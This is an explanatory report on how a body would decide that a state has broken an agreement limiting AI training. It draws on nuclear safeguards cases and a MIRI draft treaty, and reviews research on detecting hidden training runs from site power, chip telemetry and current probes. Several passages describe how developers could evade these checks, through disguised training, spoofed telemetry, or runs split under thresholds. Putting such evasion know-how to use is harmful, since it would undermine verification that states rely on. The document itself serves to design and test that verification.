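# Deciding whether a state has broken an AI agreement: evidence, procedure and disputed findings

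## What a finding of noncompliance is and where AI agreements stand

A finding of noncompliance is a formal decision that a party to an international agreement has failed to meet its obligations. Only a body authorised by the agreement can make one. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have long had procedures for reaching such decisions. An agreement that limits artificial intelligence (AI) development would need one too, because a government that gives up training larger models will want to know whether its rivals have done the same, and the evidence will often be incomplete. No such procedure has yet been tested under an AI agreement, so most of what follows draws on older treaties and draft agreements.

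### From declaration to response

Much of the vocabulary comes from two organisations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under a safeguards agreement, each state must declare its nuclear material and let the agency verify it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention by collecting declarations, overseeing the destruction of weapons and inspecting chemical plants. Both have a technical secretariat, the permanent expert staff that monitors, inspects and reports. Both also have a governing board of state representatives, which receives the secretariat's reports and votes on them.

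The sequence begins with a rule and a declaration, in which a state tells the secretariat what it possesses, where, and what it uses it for. The secretariat then monitors the declared sites with instruments and visits, while other states watch through their national technical means (their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence). When someone eventually observes something that does not fit the declaration, it is only an anomaly until someone explains it. The secretariat or another party asks the state for clarification, and the matter may end there if the cause was a broken sensor or a wrong entry in a form. If the answer is unsatisfactory, inspectors go to the site and the secretariat reports what they saw. The board then decides whether the facts amount to a breach, and that decision is the finding. The response comes last and can range from closer monitoring to sanctions. Real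 cases skip some of these steps and repeat others.

An instrument can establish only that a building drew a certain amount of power on a certain night. Deciding whether the activity inside was the one the agreement forbids takes judgement about the wording of the rule, what the state declared, any exemptions, and how much doubt the deciding body will tolerate. The parties will accept the result more readily from a body they empowered in advance than from a rival state whose satellite collected the evidence. A state with no satellites of its own has a particular interest in having such a body, because a finding may be the only account of the facts it can rely on when others ask it to join in sanctions.

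How states respond to a breach depends on what measures they can sustain, whom they need as an ally and how dangerous they think the breach is. A separate finding lets governments agree about what happened while they still disagree about the remedy. In practice the separation is imperfect, because a board member who fears the sanctions has a reason to vote against the finding, whatever the evidence. A separate finding also takes time, which may be the more serious problem for AI.

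### AI agreements as of December 2026

No international agreement in force in December 2026 appears to limit the training of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its follow-up arrangements rely on reporting and discussion rather than inspectors or cameras. According to Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the parties meet in a Conference of the Parties and submit reports, and each must set up an independent oversight mechanism at home.

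The convention does not cover national defence, and it does not oblige parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train the largest model in the world and remain outside the convention until release, provided its tests posed no such threat. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, but even then it would not limit training.

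The United States and China, where most frontier development takes place, have instead agreed to a formal dialogue on AI and a bilateral channel for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the plan for a dialogue in May 2026, as the South China Morning Post reported, and both sides announced the dialogue and the channel in September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which nearly match. Both quoted passages describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents, and neither sets any limits. The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

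In a speech in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He described the incident channel as still being set up. *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report based on the official text of the speech, adds that each country would use the channel to notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. These notifications would be warnings rather than responses to accusations, and without an agreed limit an accusation would have no basis. The channel might one day carry requests for clarification, but neither government has described it in those terms.

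Later in November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), described Xi's position more generally, saying that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. This understanding covers the use of AI in war and does not limit the size of training runs. At the regional summit in Shenzhen on the day of their meeting, Trump also said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges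 U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Even a willing government would currently have trouble with the first step of the sequence, because it lacks some of the information it would need to declare. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 opinion article, that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China has wide authority over its companies but divides oversight of AI among several agencies. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time. They are writing about incident reports, but a register of chips and training runs would also require a reporting duty on companies, probably a heavier one.

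### The MIRI draft

The most detailed available draft of a treaty that does limit training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the draft and a commentary on each article. The treaty is meant to postpone artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states.

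The draft's main limits apply to training runs. A training run is any computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so adjusting an existing model counts as training. Inference is the computation that runs a finished model, for example to answer a user's question, without changing its parameters. The size of a training run is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer.

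Under the draft, any training run above 10^24 FLOP is illegal. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs advance approval and may be monitored, while smaller runs are subject to neither requirement. Further training of existing models has a stricter ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, because many of those models have already passed 10^24 FLOP and their parameters are public. The ban would cover training on a scale that developers already use. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft uses computation as a stand-in that inspectors can measure. They call their numbers best guesses.

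The draft also counts chips, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility. Each party has 120 days to submit a register of these clusters, with locations, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and must update it at least every 90 days. Monitoring may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to see whether the results match. The IAEA's work is a precedent for monitoring on this scale. Scher and colleagues cite its figures of over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities worldwide.

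The agreement also includes the later steps. A Coalition Technical Body serves as the secretariat, and an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, serves as the governing board and decides by consensus. A party with a concern notifies the other party, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. The Council can then call for an inspection at short notice and determine whether a violation occurred. If it finds one, it can require extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which may extend to disabling the chips. This wording is permissive, so a finding does not commit the Council to any particular response. Under the opening article, the parties accept the procedure in order to minimise unnecessary Protective Actions. Without it, a state might disable another's data centre because of a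 mistaken belief about what goes on inside.

Scher and colleagues do not expect anyone to sign the draft agreement soon. They write that the political will does not yet exist, and they propose a staged path that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. They also concede that precedent shows only that states can agree to a mechanism, not that it will work for AI. The draft is useful here mainly because it is specific enough to test against a case.

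### A site with 20,000 chips

Suppose a party to an agreement like this one declares a data centre with 20,000 H100-equivalents and says the site runs only finished models. The monitoring equipment later raises an alarm because the pattern of activity suggests training.

The dispute is about what the chips at the site were doing. Permitted and forbidden uses look similar in many ways from outside, since the same chips in the same building can do either. Nobody disputes that the site exists. It is on the register, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, half the size of this one.

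A short calculation shows how much a violator could achieve and how fast. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's speed, and chips that run at half their theoretical maximum. These adjustments cancel out, leaving each chip at about 10^15 FLOP per second. The whole site would then perform about 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reach 10^24 FLOP in about 50,000 seconds. The table compares this with the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored.

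| Threshold in the draft | What applies above it | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 20,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Advance approval, possible monitoring | 7.3 days | About 8 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models | About 73 days | About 84 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training runs | 2 years | About 14 hours |

These figures are optimistic for the violator because they assume that it commits every chip to a single run and that the run goes smoothly. But the conclusion holds even with only a tenth of the chips, which would still reach 10^24 FLOP in just under six days while the rest could keep serving users.

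The alarm could have several causes. A sensor may have failed, or the operator may have installed new software for serving models that looks like training from the outside. Engineers may have briefly adjusted a model, which would contradict the declaration even if the change was too small to need approval. Or the state may be training a model that the agreement forbids. The sequence is meant to distinguish these causes, but it gives the accused state five days to explain. In that time, the chips running at full speed could complete a run of about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

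The draft partly addresses this. If the Technical Body judges that its methods cannot give sufficient assurance about a site, the hardware there must be switched off, and inspectors or approved instruments must confirm that it stays off. This does not require a finding of noncompliance, although either Council member can veto the Technical Body's decision. If everybody cooperated, a shutdown would stop a forbidden run within hours of the alarm. It would also cut off the users of a site whose only fault was a bad sensor, and it would not settle whether the site's owner had broken the agreement.

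## What counts as noncompliance

Whether the owner of the 20,000-chip site has broken the agreement depends partly on what the agreement counts as a breach. The nuclear record offers limited help in defining one. The IAEA's Board of Governors found six states in noncompliance between 1991 and 2011, and made a further finding against Iran in 2025. But John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, observed in *IAEA safeguards* (2022) that neither "noncompliance" nor "diversion", the misuse that safeguards exist to detect, had an accepted definition. He had by then been asking the Board for guidelines for well over a decade.

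### Five things that are easily confused

The alarm at the data centre is an anomaly. Carlson distinguishes anomalies from discrepancies, which are inconsistencies that the state and the inspectors can easily resolve. An anomaly is more troubling because it could point to a forbidden use or prevent the inspectors from reaching any conclusion. Nobody has established any wrongdoing at this stage, so intent doesn't matter yet. But an anomaly that the state never explains can lead to a finding of noncompliance.

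A state that omits something it had to declare, or declares it late, has already committed a breach, though often a routine one. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), an American research institute, used the IAEA's annual safeguards report to list accounting reports that arrived more than forty days late. Brazil sent over 180 of them, or 18% of those due, Egypt twenty, Thailand sixteen (81%) and Syria two, which were all it had to send. A late report is a breach even if the delay was unintended. Intent matters when the Board decides how serious an omission is. In *Defining Noncompliance* (2009), Carlson would look for falsehoods, attempts at concealment, and material or activities with a possible use in weapons. A missing entry for a data centre could likewise be a clerk's oversight or part of a plan to hide a training run.

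A state refuses to cooperate when it keeps inspectors from doing what the agreement entitles them to do and makes no good-faith effort to find another way. A serious safety problem can excuse a delay, provided the state and the agency promptly arrange an alternative. Otherwise the state's motive is irrelevant, so a government that turns inspectors away to protect military secrets obstructs the agreement just as much as one that is hiding a weapons plant. Carlson considers such obstruction enough for a finding of noncompliance, even if nobody ever learns what the state was protecting.

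In the nuclear system, the core prohibition is on diversion, the use of nuclear material for weapons by a state that has promised to use it peacefully. Diversion is therefore defined partly by purpose. Inspectors do not have to show that someone removed material from a declared plant, and undeclared material also counts, since otherwise a state could escape the ban by declaring nothing. The MIRI draft's central rule, by contrast, bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP regardless of the developer's intent.

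Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, violating a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose is a material breach, which other parties can invoke as a ground for suspending or ending the treaty. The article does not mention the violator's motive or the size of the violation. Carlson equates noncompliance with a material breach of the safeguards agreement, but adds that the violation must be serious enough to deserve the attention of the UN Security Council. An AI agreement would do better to separate noncompliance from material breach, because a board may want to record a violation without giving every other party an argument for leaving.

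It also matters which treaty the state has broken. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards, but the details are in a separate agreement between each state and the agency. Arms Control Law's *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013), a post on a legal blog, argues that the NPT only obliges a state to conclude that agreement, so breaking the agreement does not in itself breach the NPT. James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, wanted governments to agree on the opposite view so that the Security Council would respond faster, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Deterring Safeguards Violations* (2009). Carlson also treats safeguards noncompliance as a violation of the NPT. The same dispute could arise over AI, because Scher and colleagues expect the contents of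 their draft to be covered by several agreements in practice. A state could then break a monitoring protocol while insisting that it had kept the treaty on training.

### The two IAEA tests

The first test is in the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty. Under Article XII.C, inspectors report any noncompliance with a safeguards agreement to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to immediately remedy any noncompliance "which it finds to have occurred", and must report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The article suits clear cases, such as when inspectors catch a state diverting material or the state refuses to let them in.

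Paragraph 19 of the model safeguards agreement, the template for agreements under the NPT, also lets the Board make these reports if the agency is "not able to verify" that the state has kept its material out of weapons. Suppose some plutonium is missing and the state cannot account for it. Inspectors need only show that, after their inspections and the state's explanations, they still cannot verify that the plutonium did not go to weapons. If the Board needed proof of diversion, they would have to find a weapon, or at least the workshop for making one.

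The negotiators chose this wording deliberately. According to a history of the talks by American participants, on which Carlson relies, they doubted that the agency would ever be able to prove diversion and wanted the Board to have its powers "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance". Carlson therefore reads the "may" in paragraph 19 as giving the Board a power, not as allowing it to find noncompliance and then keep the finding from the Security Council. Another paragraph defines the aim of safeguards as detecting diversion to weapons or "for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to establish what the material was for. A state close to exposure would probably shut inspectors out and argue about whether that counts as noncompliance, so if the Board waited for proof of a weapons programme, the state might already have a weapon by the time the Board acted.

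A test of this kind could also punish a state for gaps in the agency's own monitoring. Paragraph 19 therefore requires the Board to consider how much assurance the safeguards have provided and to give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The negotiators wanted to protect states from accusations over trivial matters unrelated to diversion. But if a state does not take the chance to explain itself, the Board has a further ground for acting. Paragraph 18 also lets the Board demand that the state take urgent steps, and a state that ignores such a demand is refusing to cooperate.

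The MIRI draft's rules on findings have no equivalent to paragraph 19, which allows a formal report against a state when its compliance cannot be verified. The closest provision is a shutdown rule for sites that the Technical Body cannot verify, which leaves open whether the state has broken the agreement. This milder rule seems preferable for AI for now, since a failure to verify may be due more to immature instruments than to the state's conduct. Its weakness is that a state could remove the cameras and then accept a shutdown, in which case it might face a finding for removing them but might never face one for what the chips had been doing.

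### Similar failures, different labels

Romania, Libya, South Korea and Egypt all failed to declare nuclear activities, but the Board found only Romania and Libya in noncompliance. The table's factors come from a comparison Carlson compiled from IAEA reports. Fissile material here means material, such as plutonium or enriched uranium, that could fuel a weapon.

| Factor | Romania | Libya | South Korea | Egypt |
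|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion or evidence of a weapons purpose | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Programme with possible weapons-related elements | Planned | Yes | No | No |
| Undeclared production of fissile material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but without separating plutonium |
| Intention to scale up production | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Obstruction of safeguards | No | No | No | No |
| Outcome at the Board | Noncompliance (1992) | Noncompliance (2004) | No finding (2004) | No finding (2005) |

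Libya had admitted to working for years on a secret weapons programme, but the IAEA Director General's report of February 2004 avoided the word "noncompliance" and described Libya as in breach of its obligation to comply. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, sees no real difference between the two phrases (*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, 2009). In March 2004 the IAEA Board found Libya in noncompliance, but it reported this to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended Libya for taking corrective action. The Council's president then welcomed Libya's cooperation, and in 2008 Libya took a seat on the Council.

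In 2004, South Korea disclosed that scientists at its atomic energy research institute had carried out undeclared laboratory experiments, including enriching uranium and separating plutonium. It did so while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens what a state must declare. The government said it had not known about or authorised the experiments. The Board's chairman called the failure to report them a "serious concern" but noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no indication the work had continued. The Board adopted no resolution.

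Egypt had failed to declare 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal, 9.5 kg of thorium compounds and fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10%. Its scientists had also irradiated and dissolved small amounts of uranium and thorium between 1990 and 2003 without telling the agency. Egypt blamed a lack of clarity about its obligations. Here too the Board responded only with a chairman's summary.

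The two pairs of cases in Carlson's table differ in whether there was evidence of a weapons purpose and an intention to scale up. Undeclared production appears in all four columns and obstruction in none, so neither can explain the different outcomes. The length of the investigation can't explain them either, because Romania's case closed after a single report, like South Korea's and Egypt's, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*. But Carlson filled in his table after the Board had decided, and a critic could dispute some entries. Goldschmidt notes that South Korea at first took steps that could look like attempts at concealment. He also suspects that politics helped South Korea, because it was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme and the Board had not yet declared Iran's much graver violations to be noncompliance.

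### A fixed rule or the Board's judgement

Goldschmidt thinks the Board got South Korea and Egypt wrong. In his view, failing to declare nuclear material or activities is noncompliance if it lasted a long time or the state deliberately concealed it. He does not accept small quantities as an excuse, because Iran tested centrifuges with only 1.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride and the Board did not consider that trivial. He also rejects the defence that scientists had published some of Egypt's work, because a state with a secret programme could publish a paper somewhere and claim a minor oversight when the agency found out.

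Goldschmidt's larger worry is precedent, since Iran had tried to exploit inconsistencies in how the agency reports violations. He proposes that any report the Director General makes to the Board about a particular state's safeguards should count as a report of noncompliance unless it states otherwise. Some governments might fear that the secretariat would then hide awkward cases in its annual report, but Goldschmidt doubts that it would risk its credibility. The handling of Libya's case supports his proposal because it shows that a finding of noncompliance need not lead to punishment.

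Carlson calls this approach rigid. Read literally, Article XII.C covers a failure to meet any condition of a safeguards agreement, but applying it that way would fill the Security Council's agenda with cases that have no bearing on peace and security. He would have the Board ask whether a breach matters for the spread of weapons. Relevant facts include the type and quantity of material, any pattern of earlier breaches, and whether the state obstructed inspectors. He argues that judgement need not be political if the Board works from guidelines everyone understands. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, doubts that guidelines would help much, because disputes over interpretation are most likely in marginal cases. He would let the Board and the secretariat be flexible.

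Goldschmidt and Carlson disagree less than they seem to. Goldschmidt concedes that the Board need not make a formal finding when it judges that the circumstances do not warrant one, and Carlson warns that missing clear cases would irreparably damage confidence in the agency. Much of the difficulty arises because the Statute obliges the Board to refer every finding to the Security Council, which gives the Board a reason to make fewer findings. The MIRI draft contains no such obligation, so Goldschmidt's approach would be easier to adopt. The draft's Council could record every breach that fits the definition and use its discretion when choosing the response.

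### Five cases under the MIRI draft

The draft does not grade violations, so any violation is enough for the Council to act. Disputes would therefore centre on the definitions.

A training run that ends 3% over 10^24 FLOP breaks the limit, because the draft allows no general margin of error, although the Technical Body can authorise exceptions for specific activities. The excess alone is 3 × 10^22 FLOP, three times the size at which a run needs approval, and the whole 20,000-chip site could perform it in about 25 minutes. The draft counts operations either at their 16-bit equivalent or in the format the chips used, whichever total is higher. It is less clear which operations belong to the run. Developers may repeat computation after a crash, and in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, the model generates large numbers of trial answers. A developer and an inspector who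 treated these differently could easily disagree by more than 3%. The Director-General can also change the limit immediately for thirty days if delay would pose a security risk, and it is unclear what would happen to a run that was lawful when it began.

A developer might instead build one model through many smaller runs. Stages of just under 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and slightly more than a hundred of them would pass 10^24 FLOP. The draft has no explicit rule for adding them up. Its definition of pre-training favours doing so, since it treats the initial optimisation of a model's parameters as a single training run. But post-training, the later training of an existing model, counts as a separate run with its own ceiling, which favours counting the stages separately. A run split between buildings would still count as one run, because the definition doesn't tie a run to one place, but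 it would be harder to detect. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that developers will be able to train large models across several data centres with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification must cover small sites too.

Under the draft, any training of an AI created before the agreement counts as post-training, even if it uses the same methods as the original training, so the ceiling is 10^23 FLOP. But the draft does not settle whether ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model would be one breach or ten lawful runs. It also does not establish when an altered model becomes a new one, which has a higher limit of 10^24 FLOP. For example, a developer could add layers to an old model, or train a fresh model on the old one's answers. Scher and colleagues explain in their commentary that they meant the lower ceiling for models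 that predate the agreement, but the treaty text also covers the post-training of new models.

An undeclared cluster of 20 H100-equivalents is over the limit of 16 and must be registered, whatever its owner uses it for. Broken chips count as working ones until the Technical Body certifies their destruction, so the owner cannot get under the limit by showing that five of the chips are broken. A cluster with more than 1,280 GB of memory is also covered, even if its chips are slow. Deciding which chips form a cluster is harder. Three eight-chip servers in one building do, but the draft does not specify whether two neighbouring buildings with ten chips each count as the same place. If the owner networks the chips to work together, they form a cluster regardless. The draft also leaves a gap at exactly 16 H100-equivalents, because the duty to declare applies only above 16 and the exemption only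 below it.

The government's responsibility for such a cluster is also uncertain, because it must ensure that every covered cluster is in a declared facility but need only make "reasonable efforts" to detect new ones. A cluster of twenty H100s would take about a year and seven months to reach 10^24 FLOP, so one such cluster looks like a minor reporting failure, while several hundred would suggest a plan.

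The last case is a company that conducts a forbidden run without its government's knowledge. Parties promise not to "permit" such runs, and a government that did not know about a run may not have permitted it. But each party must also prevent forbidden development within its jurisdiction and report every run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, including those by private companies. A government that missed the run has done neither, even if it acted honestly. Once it discovers the run, it must halt and report it. The draft does not settle whether a prompt report clears the government or only counts in its favour, as South Korea's cooperation did.

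The stakes would be higher than they were for South Korea because, under the draft's definitions, AI development that breaks the training limits without the Technical Body's explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An approved run that overshot by 3% might escape this assumption, depending on how far its approval extended, but a company's secret run would not. The clause offers no way to rebut the assumption, whereas paragraph 19 guarantees a state the chance to reassure the Board. Any party may take Protective Actions as a last resort if there is credible evidence that a state "or other actor" is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Because the aim would be assumed, another party could claim the right to disable the company's chips before the Council had decided whether the government had violated anything.

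## What evidence about AI training can show

Showing that a site exists is easier than showing what its chips compute. At the declared 20,000-chip site, only the use of the chips is in doubt. But a government could train a forbidden model at a site it never declared, and the accuser would then have to find the site before showing what it was used for.

### Finding chips and sites

In chip accounting, inspectors compare the number of chips that factories have made with the number at declared sites and try to explain the difference. The number made is fairly easy to obtain because so few companies make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

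Locating chips after they leave the factory is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Epoch counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

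A million chips would fill fifty sites like the one in the running example. Probably nobody has gathered them in one place, but a violator of the MIRI draft would need far fewer. A thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days. Chip accounting is therefore too imprecise at present to rule out a forbidden run, although it can make a very large one implausible. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch, which looked only for large facilities, identified the sites of only 15% of the chips.

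Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. That combination is unusual, since only 3% of US commercial buildings up to about nine times that size have a cooling tower. The cooling units for 1,000 H100-equivalents look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on an open-source classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the smaller ones. Four misses are thin evidence about where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody was trying to hide the sites in the sample. If a state does conceal its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out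 that clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected.

A power company would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines (of which the US government has identified 137) also draw power day and night. Electricity records can therefore suggest where to look, and a satellite image may then confirm that the building is a data centre, but neither shows whether the chips inside are training a model.

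### The rhythm of training

Once inspectors have a site to watch, its power draw can provide evidence of what the chips inside are doing. In a large training run, many chips work in step. They compute at high power for a fraction of a second, exchange results at lower power, and start again, so the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no shared rhythm, because users' requests arrive at different times and the software constantly regroups them.

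*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a test for this rhythm. A program cuts the power record into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then finds the strongest path from frame to frame that does not jump too much in frequency. It has to follow a path because the rhythm of a real run drifts, for example when chips overheat or a network link slows down. If the inspectors control the meter, the test needs only two or more readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

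The researchers had no power records from a real data centre, so they simulated them. In each compliant site, inference accounted for 90% of peak power and small training jobs for the rest. In each violating site, one large training run replaced the inference. The researchers generated 200 five-minute records of each kind and set the test's threshold so that 1% of the compliant records raised an alarm. The test detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, and all of them when the rhythm of their power use drifted moderately. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

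Disguising AI training makes it harder to detect. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at various strengths, for a total of 46 settings. In 43 of them, the test still caught at least 95% of records. A further variant, the strongest disguise they found, hid 73% of the five-minute records. Training a small language model with this disguise took 93% more computation to reach the same quality, or 81% more after they tuned the method.

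A training run usually lasts much longer than five minutes, so weak evidence can accumulate. For the longer test, Kimpson and colleagues gave each five-minute window a score, p, the share of compliant windows that look at least as much like training as it does. They converted each p into a factor of 1/(2√p) and kept a running product of these factors through the day. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by five, while one with p = 1 halves it. The alarm sounds when the product exceeds 1,000, which would take five consecutive windows with p = 0.01, or 25 minutes.

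Against the strongest disguise, this test caught 44% of 200 simulated runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Watching for longer would probably not have caught many more, because for 25 of the 26 runs it missed, the running total did not grow on average. The site in the running example could pass 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours, so most of the alarms would come before the breach was complete, but some would come after.

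### Measurements at the chip

Readings from individual chips give more detail than the power draw of a whole building. Every recent Nvidia chip reports its power use, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and video processing. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft agreement depends on methods of this kind.

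Rahman and Tajdari's classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on data from runs it had not been trained on. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. Training leaves a trace in these readings partly because working out how to adjust a model takes about twice as much computation as producing an answer. Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% when the evader knew how the previous classifier worked and used a method that the new one had not been trained on. Disguised training spread over several chips was easier to detect. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, though no test used more than eight chips.

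These results hold only if the readings are genuine. Without protected hardware, an operator who controls a chip's software could send false readings or replay old ones, so a clean record from a suspected violator would be very weak evidence of compliance. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for protected hardware that would read the counters and sign the data before the operator could alter them.

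Inspectors can avoid this dependence by bringing their own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 ordinary five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and another 680 recordings of disguised training. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even on language models absent from its training data. It detected at least 99% of three kinds of disguised training when built using examples of only the other kinds. For a fourth kind, detection fell to between 48% and 88%, then rose to at least 98% when they added a check for one brief feature of training. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. The drawback of this method is that somebody needs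 access to the hardware to attach the probes and make sure they stay attached.

Both classifiers had to learn from examples of training. Inspectors could instead record the work a site has declared and look for anything that differs from it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically about three seconds after they began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. The monitor raised no alarms during that half hour of inference, which is too short a period to rule out a rate of up to six false alarms an hour.

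An alarm from this monitor means the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. When the chip ran ordinary non-AI programs that had not been declared, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards. The method depends on recordings of declared work. If these are incomplete or an operator has tampered with them, the monitor can fail without any outward sign, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training.

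### Innocent work that looks like training

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) warned that power measurements alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. It also noted that no published study had measured how often power-based detection raised false alarms. The later experiments measured some of those error rates and showed how much the rates depend on what an honest site is doing.

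Kimpson and colleagues simulated five activities that produce no trained model. Three were a non-AI program with a cycle similar to that of training, a chip's power controller switching back and forth, and user requests arriving in regular bursts. The other two performed some or all of the calculations of training but never used them to update a model. Three decision rules, including two that learned from examples, flagged each activity as training in at least 97% of records, because the rules detect a regular schedule and all five activities have one. Kimpson and colleagues add that servers that only process users' prompts, or a large batch of model evaluations, could also be flagged.

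Reading prompts is a particular problem because every AI service does it. During inference, the chip first reads the whole prompt, which takes intense computation, and then produces the answer piece by piece, which depends more on memory speed. Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to his own recordings. The one they had hardened against disguise flagged all of the honest prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of it but completely missed one of his disguised runs. An inspector could not have predicted these results from the classifiers themselves. His recordings came from the same model of chip as theirs, so a classifier that works well in one laboratory could do badly at a site with different software.

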